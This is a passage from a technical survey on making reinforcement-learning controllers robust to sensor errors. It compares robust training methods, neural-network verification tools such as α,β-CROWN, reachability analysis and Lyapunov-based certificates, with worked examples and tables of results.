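Wendl and colleagues used CORA's set calculations in training, so a gain that appeared only with CORA could have been an artefact. Gains also appeared with the other three programs, which makes that unlikely.

The factor of nine applies to what the programs could prove, so part of it may reflect tighter proofs rather than a larger true margin. The tests with attacks gave a different ranking in at least one case. In an earlier version of the paper, Wendl and colleagues reported that, on the vertical quadrotor, controllers trained against two particular attacks did best under those attacks, although their proven limits were no better than those of standard controllers. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the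 worst error, so the tests may have missed the set-based controller's advantage. The comparison also leaves out the convex-relaxation regulariser, the closest relative of set-based training.

The variant that penalises only the action set had the best proven returns at large perturbation budgets, but it could do worse than standard training when errors were small or absent. The vertical quadrotor, for example, flew more slowly and reached its target later. Splitting the penalty equally between the action set and the critic's estimates recovered most of this loss while staying about as robust. Training time grew by about 60% on the pendulum for the variant that needs less computation, but nearly eightfold on Hopper. No existing program could verify the Hopper controllers, so the only evidence of robustness there is better worst-case returns under random noise and one type of attack.

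### Whether robustness must cost performance

In theory, a controller can have both the best natural return and full robustness if no allowed error changes which action is optimal. The experiments above gave mixed results. The smoothness regulariser improved the humanoid's natural return by about a quarter but halved HalfCheetah's.

Li, Lv and colleagues argue that much of the apparent conflict is a failure of optimisation. They compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest adversary they could compute, and with BARPO, their own milder method. The table gives natural return, then the lowest return under six attacks, as medians over 17 training runs.

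| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary improved the return under every attack but reduced the natural return by 32% to 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues explain this by noting that gradient training can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the network weights improves the return, even if better controllers exist. When training maximizes return under the strongest attack, fragile controllers score poorly, so regions of low return separate the robust ones. Training then easily gets stuck on a controller that is robust but mediocre. In an example with two states and two actions, about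 a third of the starting policies ended up at such a local optimum.

BARPO trains the controller under attack, but its adversary is optimised to change the controller's action as much as possible instead of minimising its return, which leaves fewer deep valleys. The full method also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. Without that objective, the milder adversary raised natural returns by 75% to 156% over training against the strongest adversary, and it also raised the lowest returns under attack.

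BARPO beat training against the strongest adversary on both measures for every robot, so the large losses in natural return were not necessary for robustness. Its natural return was at most 7% below that of ordinary PPO, and on two robots it was higher. The size of this gap depends on the baseline, however. Ordinary PPO's return on HalfCheetah was 5,048 here but 7,117 in the 2021 experiments, and BARPO's 4,837 is 32% below the higher figure. The experiments also don't test the theory directly, because the theory allows only errors that leave the optimal action unchanged, while the attacks could use any error in a fixed box. Even BARPO's controllers lost between a third and two thirds of their return under the strongest attack.

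Venkatesh and colleagues study a way to gain robustness without retraining the network. Their controller keeps track of every state consistent with its readings and past actions, and takes the action whose worst estimated value over this set is highest. On CartPole the set is a box. At each step the controller discards the states the new reading rules out, then uses the equations of motion to calculate where the remaining states could move next. As long as the equations and the assumed error limit are correct, the box always contains the true state. But the controller evaluates only 16 points in the box, so its choice of action carries no guarantee.

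This worst-case rule, applied at a budget of 0.05 to the standard CartPole networks without retraining, kept the full return of 500 on clean readings, under uniform noise, and under a random search for harmful readings. When the same networks acted on the readings directly, they averaged about 291 under noise and 300 under the search. Continuing to train the networks with the rule gave slightly lower returns, 484 under noise and 459 under the search, so the robustness came from using the rule at test time and not from further training. The rule increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 1.14 milliseconds, still far below CartPole's 20-millisecond step. The protection weakened at larger budgets. With errors only in the pole's sensors, the lowest average return over two training runs was 140 at a budget of 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

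The worst-case rule did not reduce performance on clean CartPole readings, but it did far worse than the standard controller on a five-by-five grid. Each step there loses 1 point, reaching a cell with gold earns 10, and reaching a cell with a bomb loses 10. Without attack, the standard controller averaged 7.35, whereas the controller trained and tested with the rule averaged −687. It usually could not rule out three or four neighbouring cells, and it avoided the bomb so cautiously that 70% of its clean episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. The values it had learned were mostly sound, since acting on them directly gave a median return of 7.09. Under the worst of 21 attackers or no attack, the rule improved the average only from −969 to −744.

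The difference between the two tasks fits the theory. A CartPole controller can usually recover from one wrong push, so its choice of action is rarely critical when the state is slightly uncertain. On the grid, neighbouring cells can require opposite moves. But part of the loss occurs because the rule doesn't plan moves to reduce uncertainty about the state. Moves into a wall leave the agent in place, so walking towards a safe corner could bring all the possible positions together.

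### Fragility outside the training budget

Robust training can also make controllers more vulnerable in ways that tests within the training budget don't detect. Korkmaz also tried the blurred, shifted and rotated game images on controllers trained with the Q-learning version of the smoothness regulariser. These controllers were more vulnerable to several of the changes than ordinarily trained controllers were. Such changes can lie far outside the box used in training, which explains why the training might not help, but not why it would make the controllers worse.

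## Proofs about a single decision of the controller

The most mature proof methods cover one decision at a time. They take a true state $s$ and check whether any reading in $B_\varepsilon(s)$ changes the controller's action.

Suppose the network has one output per action and the controller picks the action with the highest output. If it picks action $a$ at the true state, the proof has to show, for every other action $b$, that

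$$\min_{\hat s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} \bigl[f_a(\hat s) - f_b(\hat s)\bigr] > 0,$$

where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the outputs for the two actions. For a controller with continuous actions, the proof has to show that the action stays within a chosen distance $d$ of the original one.

A verification method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a reading that violates it. A sound but incomplete method may give no answer even when the property is true.

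### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. If the input ranges of a linear layer have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output ranges have centres $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $W$ is the weight matrix, $b$ the offset, and $|W|$ the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The ReLU function, $\max(0,y)$, never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

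Consider an invented CartPole controller that computes $z = 2(\text{angle}) + (\text{angular velocity})$ and pushes right when

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.2) - 0.1$$

is positive. This happens exactly when $z > 0.1$. Suppose $z = 0.4$ at the true state and each of the two readings can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. The computed $z$ can then be wrong by up to $3\varepsilon$, and the action changes only when $0.4 - 3\varepsilon$ falls to 0.1. The true margin of this decision is therefore 0.1.

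Interval propagation gives a lower bound of $0.4 - 3\varepsilon$ on the first ReLU and an upper bound of $0.2 + 3\varepsilon$ on the second. These imply $g \ge 0.1 - 6\varepsilon$, and this lower bound is positive only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.017. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest possible $z$ in one unit with the highest possible $z$ in the other, although both units receive the same $z$.

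### Linear bounds

The CROWN family of methods avoids much of this loss by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants, so that the dependence on the readings is kept. If a unit's input $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$ and both are positive, ReLU simply returns $y$. If both are negative, it returns zero. If the range includes zero, then

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

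The method finds a lower bound on $g$ by starting at the output and working backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and with its upper line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear lower bound, $g(\hat s) \ge A\cdot\hat s + k$, for every reading $\hat s$ in the box. The minimum of this bound over the box is $A\cdot s + k - \varepsilon\lVert A\rVert_1$, where $\lVert A\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

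In the example, both units are always active for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.067, so the two $z$ terms cancel and the lower bound on $g$ is 0.1. For larger $\varepsilon$ the second unit may switch off, so the upper line replaces its output. The bound is lowest at the smallest $z$, where this line equals zero, which gives $g \ge 0.3 - 3\varepsilon$. This stays positive until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1, so linear bounds prove the full true margin, six times what intervals prove for the same controller.

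The size of the gap depends on the state:

| $z$ at the true state | Action | True margin | Proved by intervals | Proved by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | Right | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | Right | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | Right | 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.3 |

The controller behaves symmetrically around $z = 0.1$, but the margin proved with intervals is six times as large at $z = -0.2$ as at $z = 0.4$. The interval margin is also the same for every state with $z \geq 0.15$, so ranking states by it would give a very close decision the same rank as a very safe one.

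Linear bounds are exact here because at most one unit is uncertain when the property holds. In a deep network, many units are uncertain at once, and the errors from their linear bounds add up. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice weakens the bound but never makes it false.

### Exact solvers and why the problem is hard

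Exact solvers use the fact that each ReLU has only two modes, active and inactive. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can decide the question. Mixed-integer programming represents the mode with a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input $y$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $h$, the constraints

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge y, \quad h \le u\,d, \quad h \le y - l(1-d)$$

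force $h = y$ when $d = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $d = 0$. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Marabou, search for a combination of modes and readings that is consistent with a violation. Both approaches are sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the number of mode combinations doubles with every unit.

The exact problem is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built this way from 3-SAT. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Their networks have two outputs, but a version with one output shows the idea:

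- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
- The example clause becomes the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- Each variable also adds the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1.

Let the controller push right when the sum of all these terms is positive, let the true state be 0.5 in every variable, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The controller pushes right at this state, and some reading in the box changes its action exactly when the formula has a solution. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

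This construction needs one input per logical variable, and CartPole has only four inputs. A single hidden layer of 64 units divides a four-dimensional space into at most about 679,000 linear pieces, far fewer than the $2^{64}$ combinations of modes. Exact answers are therefore more realistic for small controllers than the general result implies.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with exact search. It first computes a bound for the whole box and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each part, where the ranges are narrower and the bounds tighter. It ends when it has proved the property for every part or found a reading that violates it.

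Splitting can make even interval propagation tight enough to prove a decision. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the example, interval propagation over the whole box gives $g \ge -0.2$, which is too weak. Halving the range of each variable twice produces 16 smaller boxes, and $z$ varies by only 0.075 within each. The interval lower bound on $g$ is then at least 0.025 in every box, which proves the decision.

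The other option is to split on a unit's mode. Splitting the second ReLU in the example leaves two cases, and $g$ is exactly linear in each. β-CROWN uses such a split without calling a linear-programming solver each time, by adding a multiple of the new constraint to the bound. Where a unit's input $y$ is at most zero, adding $\beta y$ with $\beta \ge 0$ never raises the expression, so the bound stays valid. The added term also changes the coefficients of the readings, so a well-chosen $\beta$ can raise the minimum over the box. *PREMAP* (2024), which introduces a method for mapping the inputs that lead to a given output, finds that splitting the inputs is effective in low dimensions and that splitting ReLUs is necessary in high ones.

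| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | Yes | No |
| SMT or integer programming | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Branch and bound | Yes, if its bounds are | Yes, for ReLU networks, if it can split every unit and solve the linear problems that remain |

Linear bounds with branch and bound are currently the strongest combination. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Most of these problems did not involve controllers. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

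A verification program can give wrong answers even when its method is sound. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but the controller runs in floating point. A decision very close to the boundary can therefore turn out differently in practice.

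### From one proof to a distribution of margins

A verifier tests one $\varepsilon$ at a time, and bisection uses the results to find a margin for the state. The search starts with a budget at which the proof succeeds, such as zero, and a larger one at which it fails. Each step tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if the proof succeeds and the new upper end if it fails. Starting from the range 0 to 0.2, ten steps locate the limit to within 0.0002. With an incomplete method, a failure may only mean that the proof was too weak, but the largest $\varepsilon$ proved is still valid. A complete method finds a violating reading at each failure, so the true margin lies between the two ends.

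In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues speed up the search by testing several values of $\varepsilon$ in parallel and cancelling tests that earlier results make unnecessary. They measured margins for many images on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. A log-normal distribution fitted the margins of 11 of these networks. Images with large margins on one network tended to have large margins on others. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise such a distribution by a low quantile, for example the margin that 95% of inputs reach. They needed about 200 inputs to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, or about 100 if they assumed a log-normal shape.

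Neither group tested controllers. A controller that uses both actions has states arbitrarily close to the boundary between them, so its smallest margin over all states is always zero. The distribution of margins describes a controller's behaviour only if the states come from its own runs, so two controllers are evaluated on different sets of states. Consecutive states in a run are similar, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 unrelated images.

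In the two-unit example, suppose $z$ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.7. The true margins then run evenly from 0 to 0.2, with a median of 0.1, while the median margin proved by intervals is only 0.017. Yet 95% of states have a margin of at least 0.01 whether we use the true margins or those proved by intervals, because intervals happen to be exact for the closest decisions. The action certification rate, which is the share of decisions proved unchanged at a given budget, is 75% with linear bounds and 37.5% with intervals at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

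Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that proofs around individual states cover little of the input space. Image classifiers have labelled examples to check, but nobody knows in advance which action is right in each state of a control problem. They instead compare two copies of the controller, one receiving $x$ and the other $x+\delta$, and try to prove that the actions differ by at most $d$ for every $x$ in a whole operating range. This suits controllers with ordered actions, such as those that choose a video stream's bitrate, because a switch to the next bitrate may be acceptable. CartPole's only two actions are opposite pushes, so any controller that uses both would fail the test at its decision boundary.

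### The share of inputs that are unsafe

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measure how much of the input space leads to a bad action, rather than the distance to the nearest changed action. They define the Adversarial Rate as the volume of inputs that violate a stated safety property, divided by the volume of the whole input domain. Their tool ProVe computes this rate by repeatedly splitting the domain into smaller boxes, down to a set precision, and using interval propagation to label boxes safe or unsafe. For larger rates, they first use a faster method that estimates the volume with a probabilistic guarantee.

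The experiments covered two tasks. In Jumping World, an agent with noisy position readings crosses a grid and must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors detect in a neighbouring cell. In mapless navigation, a wheeled robot steers using 15 distance readings and the direction and distance to its target. The basic networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units per layer for Jumping World and 64 for the robot.

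Twenty-five Jumping World controllers completed 500 test episodes each, about 120,000 actions per controller, without a collision. ProVe nevertheless found unsafe inputs for all of them, with average Adversarial Rates of 0.05 to 0.09 for the five training seeds. Collisions occurred when the researchers tested the controllers near these inputs. The paper doesn't state the units of the rates, but they are probably percentages, because the navigation rates exceed 1. If so, 120,000 inputs drawn evenly from the domain should have included at least 60 violations. The ordinary tests found none, which suggests that the unsafe inputs lie mostly where the controllers rarely go. The Adversarial Rate gives every part of the domain equal weight, regardless of how often the controller visits it.

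On navigation, the rate predicted collisions near the unsafe inputs for one training algorithm but not for the other:

| Training algorithm | Adversarial Rate | Collision rate in ordinary tests | Collision rate near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1.0 | 1 | 12 |
| TD3 | 2.1 | 1 | 19 |
| TD3 | 4.5 | 1 | 26 |
| TD3 | 6.5 | 2 | 34 |
| PPO | 0.8 | 1 | 19 |
| PPO | 1.4 | 2 | 23 |
| PPO | 1.9 | 1 | 17 |
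| PPO | 2.1 | 1 | 20 |
| PPO | 2.8 | 2 | 21 |

The four TD3 controllers rank in the same order on both measures, but the two measures are almost unrelated for the five PPO controllers. The samples are small, and the last column is not an independent test because each controller started near its own known violations. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the PPO controllers near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, collision rates stayed between 1 and 3, close to normal, so unsafe regions differ between controllers trained in the same way. These regions also moved during training, so repairing one may create another.

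Larger networks had higher rates. From the smallest to the largest of four sizes, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.20 on Jumping World and from 1.69 to 4.59 on navigation, while the type of activation function made no consistent difference. Corsi and colleagues therefore suggest small networks for safety-critical tasks. Cyranka and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their search for bad trajectories, but they trained their small controllers to imitate a large one. Corsi and colleagues trained each size directly, so their comparison is fairer, although each average covers only four controllers and the navigation results vary widely.

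### How the tools compare on controllers

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on networks trained for CartPole, LunarLander, Dubins rejoin (an aircraft joining another in formation) and ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The networks are all fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and the tests concern sensor noise at a single decision. On one ACAS Xu property, many tools took similar times. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of decisions grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well throughout.

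The survey also compares methods that map all the inputs leading to a given action. This is harder than finding one violation, because an exact answer requires the complete region and its volume. The results come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) and are for VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead of ACAS Xu. Each entry gives the share of the region that the method covered and the time it took.

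| Method | VCAS | CartPole | LunarLander | Dubins rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100%, 6,352 s | Network too large | Network too large | Network too large |
| PREMAP | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 75.5%, 32 s | 75.1%, 85 s | 78.7%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.3 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s | 75.6%, 59 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

Coverage was near 75% on CartPole and LunarLander because the researchers set that target and the programs stopped on reaching it, so the figure doesn't show how much the methods could have covered. The target for the other tasks was 90%. PREMAP and ε-ProVe fell short only on Dubins rejoin. PREMAP ended with 1,002 pieces there, so it may have reached a limit on the number of splits, since the original *PREMAP* experiments allowed 1,000 rounds. The survey calls the mapped inputs "unsafe", but on CartPole they are simply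 the states with angular velocity between −2 and 0 in which the controller prefers one of its two pushes.

PREMAP's regions contain only correct inputs, while the two faster methods allow a small share of wrong ones. RF-ProVe uses decision trees to propose boxes, then tests about 1,380 random points in each. If all of them lead to the chosen action, it accepts the box, with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box's volume is correct. This guarantee helps estimate a region's size but doesn't establish a margin against an adversary, because wrong inputs filling 0.5% of the box in thin slivers could leave a harmful reading within reach of every state.

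Mapping where the controller takes the required action can still tell us more than a yes-or-no answer. For one box of CartPole states with a wide range of angular velocities, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that the controller did not take the required action everywhere. In 3.6 seconds, PREMAP found two regions where the controller was certain to take it, covering 94.9% of all the inputs for which it did.

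### From single decisions to a whole run

Changing the action is often harmless near CartPole's upright position, so a small margin there is weak evidence that the pole will fall. Properties like those of Corsi and colleagues cover only actions known to be unsafe, but someone has to specify which actions those are. That is easy for a step into an obstacle and difficult for a push whose effect depends on what the controller does next.

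Proofs about single decisions can sometimes cover a whole run. If the system is deterministic and no allowed reading changes the action at any state of the unperturbed run, the attacked controller takes the same first action, reaches the same second state, and continues identically to the end. The smallest margin along the run is then a valid verified margin for that starting state. It is usually tiny, because a balancing controller keeps crossing the boundary between the left and right actions. If the margins of 500 decisions were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 0.2, the smallest would average 0.0004. Proving a larger margin for the run requires following the system after an action has changed.

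The argument also fails when the proof allows the action to change slightly, as it must for continuous actions. For example, a controller might apply 50 newtons per radian of pole angle, plus a term for angular velocity, and ignore the cart's position. An angle error of 0.01 radians changes the force by at most half a newton in every state, so every decision stays within a small tolerance. But if the error is constant, the controller holds the pole slightly off vertical, and the cart has to keep accelerating to stop the pole from falling. By the usual equations of motion, the cart passes the 2.4-unit limit after six or seven seconds.

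## Proofs about the controller and its system together

A closed-loop proof includes the equations of motion, so it can show whether small errors in the action add up to a failure. It concerns a system of the form

$$x_{t+1} = f\bigl(x_t,\; \pi(x_t+\delta_t),\; w_t\bigr),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error in the reading, $w_t$ is an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $f$ gives the next state. The proof has to cover every sequence of errors and disturbances within their limits.

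### An example with an exact margin

Let the state be a single number $x$, and let the next state be $x' = 1.1x + u$. Without control, $x$ grows by 10% per step. The controller applies $u = -0.6(x+d)$, where $d$ is a reading error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the system fails when $|x|$ exceeds 1. Substituting the controller into the system gives

$$x' = 0.5x - 0.6d.$$

The worst error always pushes $x$ outwards. If $|x|$ is at most $r$ now, it is at most $0.5r + 0.6\varepsilon$ at the next step, and repeating this calculation brings the bound ever closer to $1.2\varepsilon$. The true margin over an unlimited run is therefore $1/1.2 = 0.833$ from any start in the safe set. Short runs tolerate larger errors, and from $x = 0$ no error below 1.11 can cause a failure within two steps.

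At $\varepsilon = 1$, a constant error of −1 moves the state from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the system fails at the third step. Independent uniform noise of the same maximum size puts the state outside the safe set on about 0.08% of steps. A 100-step noise test starting from 0 would show no failure at least 92% of the time, even though $\varepsilon$ is 20% above the true margin.

### Following a set of states forward

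Reachability analysis starts from the set $R_0$ of possible starting states and computes a set for each later step. Each $R_{t+1}$ must contain $f(x, \pi(x+\delta), w)$ for every $x$ in $R_t$ and every allowed $\delta$ and $w$. If all the sets up to step $T$ lie inside the safe set, no allowed disturbance can cause a failure within $T$ steps. Exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes. The proof stays valid, but the enclosures include states that the system cannot reach.

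This excess can grow quickly. Suppose a program encloses $x$ in the interval from $-r$ to $r$ and computes that $u$ lies within $\pm 0.6(r+\varepsilon)$. If it then adds the ranges of $1.1x$ and $u$, it ignores that $u$ partly cancels $1.1x$, and the new half-width is $1.7r + 0.6\varepsilon$ instead of $0.5r + 0.6\varepsilon$. With no noise, a start within 0.1 gives half-widths of 0.17, 0.29, 0.49, 0.84 and 1.42. The program can prove safety for only four steps, although the true state halves at every step. For those four steps, the largest budget it can prove is 0.026, while the true margin is 0.883.

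Keeping $u$ as a formula in $x$ removes the problem in this example. For a neural network, linear bounds on the output preserve part of the dependence of $u$ on $x$, and shapes such as zonotopes can carry it from step to step. But the dynamics also distort the sets. If a system turns a square by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the next step starts from that larger box. Splitting the starting set into pieces reduces this "wrapping effect" but takes more computation. The four programs that Wendl and colleagues timed on their obstacle task compute reachable sets of this kind.

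CartPole adds another difficulty because its controller has only two actions, pushing left and pushing right. When a set of states includes some where the controller pushes left and others where it pushes right, the program has to follow both pushes, so the number of branches can double at every step.

### Sets that the system cannot leave

A proof that covers unlimited time needs a robust invariant set, which is a set $S$ such that $f(x,\pi(x+\delta),w)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $S$ and every allowed $\delta$ and $w$. A state that starts in $S$ then stays there forever, because each step begins in $S$ again. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 satisfies this condition when $0.5 + 0.6\varepsilon \le 1$, so a single inequality gives the exact margin of 0.833.

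In most systems, the safe set is not invariant. If CartPole's pole leans 11.9° and is falling fast, it passes 12° at the next step whatever the controller does. A proof therefore needs a smaller invariant set inside the safe set, with a suitable shape in all four state dimensions. Failing to find one does not show that the controller is unsafe, since a different shape might have worked.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

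A Lyapunov function helps to find such a set and also proves convergence. It assigns each state $x$ a number $V(x)$ that plays the role of energy. The function is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it has to satisfy

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Suppose this holds at every state with $V(x) < \rho$, and these states form a bounded set. The system can then never leave the set, because $V$ only falls, and every trajectory in it converges to the target. The set is a verified part of the region of attraction.

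*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses the unstable system $x' = 2x$ to show that the decrease condition alone does not prove stability. The function $V(x) = (x^2-4)^2/5$ decreases at every step from any nonzero state within 0.5 of the target, even though the state is moving away from the target. This happens because $V$ has a local maximum at the target.

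A limit on the motor can keep the region of attraction small even when the controller is good. If the controller in the one-variable example can supply a $u$ of at most 0.05 in size, the 10% growth matches or exceeds that limit once $|x|$ reaches 0.5, so the region of attraction is exactly $|x| < 0.5$. The function $V(x) = x^2$ falls at every nonzero state in that region, so in this case it proves the entire region of attraction.

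If a single push leaves the system inside the verified region, the controller is certain to recover. The largest box around the target that fits inside the region therefore gives a verified margin for a single physical displacement, but not for errors that recur at every step.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

Finding a Lyapunov function for a neural network controller is easier if training can change both. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and $V$ together inside a box $B$ of states. Their verification condition is that every state $x_t$ in $B$ satisfies

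$$\bigl[\,V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_t) \ \text{ and }\ x_{t+1} \in B\,\bigr] \quad\text{or}\quad V(x_t) \ge \rho.$$

The second option exempts states outside the region the proof is meant to cover. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then kept only the largest set $V < \rho$ inside it. In a two-variable example where the whole square box is invariant, the older method certifies only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the older condition failed completely because a gradient search kept finding violations during training.

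Training looks for states that violate the condition, using the same kind of gradient search that testers use to attack controllers. Each update changes the controller and $V$ to remove the violations. Other terms in the objective enlarge the region and keep the network's weights small, which makes the final proof easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN runs only after training and uses branch and bound to prove that every state in the box satisfies one of the two options. Bisection then finds the largest $\rho$ that the verifier can prove.

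| System | What the controller reads | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and angular velocity | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | All six state variables | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | Six lidar distances | 8.9 hours |

In the second and fourth rows, a second network estimates the full state from the readings, and the proof treats the estimation errors as additional state variables. This gives the lidar problem eight state variables. In the angle-only task, the motor's torque is limited to a third of the largest torque gravity can exert, so near the top it can hold the rod still only within 19.5° of upright.

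Yang and colleagues plot the certified regions. With full readings, the pendulum's region contains those of all the earlier methods they compared. Their verifier took 129 seconds on a cart-pole controller trained by one of those methods, compared with 448 for the original verifier. They also found that the original verifier had skipped parts of the box for a six-variable aircraft model. After correction, it could not complete that proof.

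These guarantees assume exact equations and noise-free sensors. Only the starting state and the initial estimate of it are uncertain, so the regions cover displacements but not persistent disturbances.

### Adding bounded disturbances

A persistent disturbance usually makes exact convergence impossible. In the one-variable example, $|x|$ is certain to fall only while it is above $1.2\varepsilon$, so the best possible guarantee is that the state ends up near that distance from the target. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove guarantees of this kind for systems that follow $\dot x = f(x,u) + Gd$ in continuous time. Here $d$ is any disturbance no larger than a known limit $\bar d(x)$, and the matrix $G$ determines which variables it affects. They require

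$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) + \lVert \nabla V(x)\,G\rVert\,\bar d(x) \le -\omega(x)$$

at every state in the certified region that is at least a distance $\mu$ from the target, with $\omega(x)$ positive. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes without a disturbance. The second is the most that any allowed disturbance can add to it, so there is no need to check disturbances one by one.

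Wei and colleagues tested the method on six systems. The table shows what share of the box of states they considered was certified, where they report it, and how long a graphics processor took to verify the decrease condition.

| System | State variables | Disturbance | Certified share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Oscillating torque and friction | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | Error in turning rate | 62% | 1.9 s |
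| Third-order test system | 3 | Error in one equation | 40% | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Friction under the cart | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Sideways wind | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | Vertical force on the tip | – | 9.5 h |

The certified share on the cart-pole is small partly because the system has four dimensions. A box 48% as wide as the full one in each dimension would also fill about 5.4% of it. For a standard linear controller, the certified share was only 0.19%.

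The cart-pole disturbance is friction of about 0.02 newtons, which is tiny compared with the 80 newtons the controller can apply. The result also implies a margin for sensor errors. Wei and colleagues limit how steeply the controller can respond, so an error of length $e$ in the reading changes the force by at most $84e$ newtons. If there is no friction, the proof therefore covers errors of up to about 0.00025, because their effect is no larger than that of the friction it allows for. This is a two-hundredth of the 0.05 per variable that Venkatesh and colleagues tested on CartPole. The true margin may be much larger, because Wei and colleagues chose the friction level rather than searching for the highest they could prove, and 84 is only an upper limit on the response.

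Their algorithm can also report success when its upper and lower bounds differ by less than a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. On the three largest systems, this tolerance is larger than the required decrease in $V$ near the distance $\mu$, so a success reported this way would not strictly prove that $V$ decreases there.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, study a pendulum whose motor torque is disturbed by up to 10% of its limit. Their invariance condition is that $V(x_{t+1}) \le \rho$ whenever $V(x_t) \le \rho$, for every allowed disturbance. They also prove a bound on how strongly the disturbance affects the pendulum's motion. With their settings, this bound allows a typical deviation of 7.5 (radians and radians per second combined) under the largest disturbance, so the invariance result is more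 informative.

They compared several proofs, most of them for the same controller. The areas are in radians times radians per second.

| Controller | Function $V$ | Proof method | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | Quadratic bounds on the nonlinear terms | 0.16 |
| Initial | Initial | α,β-CROWN | 8.2 |
| Initial | Trained | α,β-CROWN | 10.8 |
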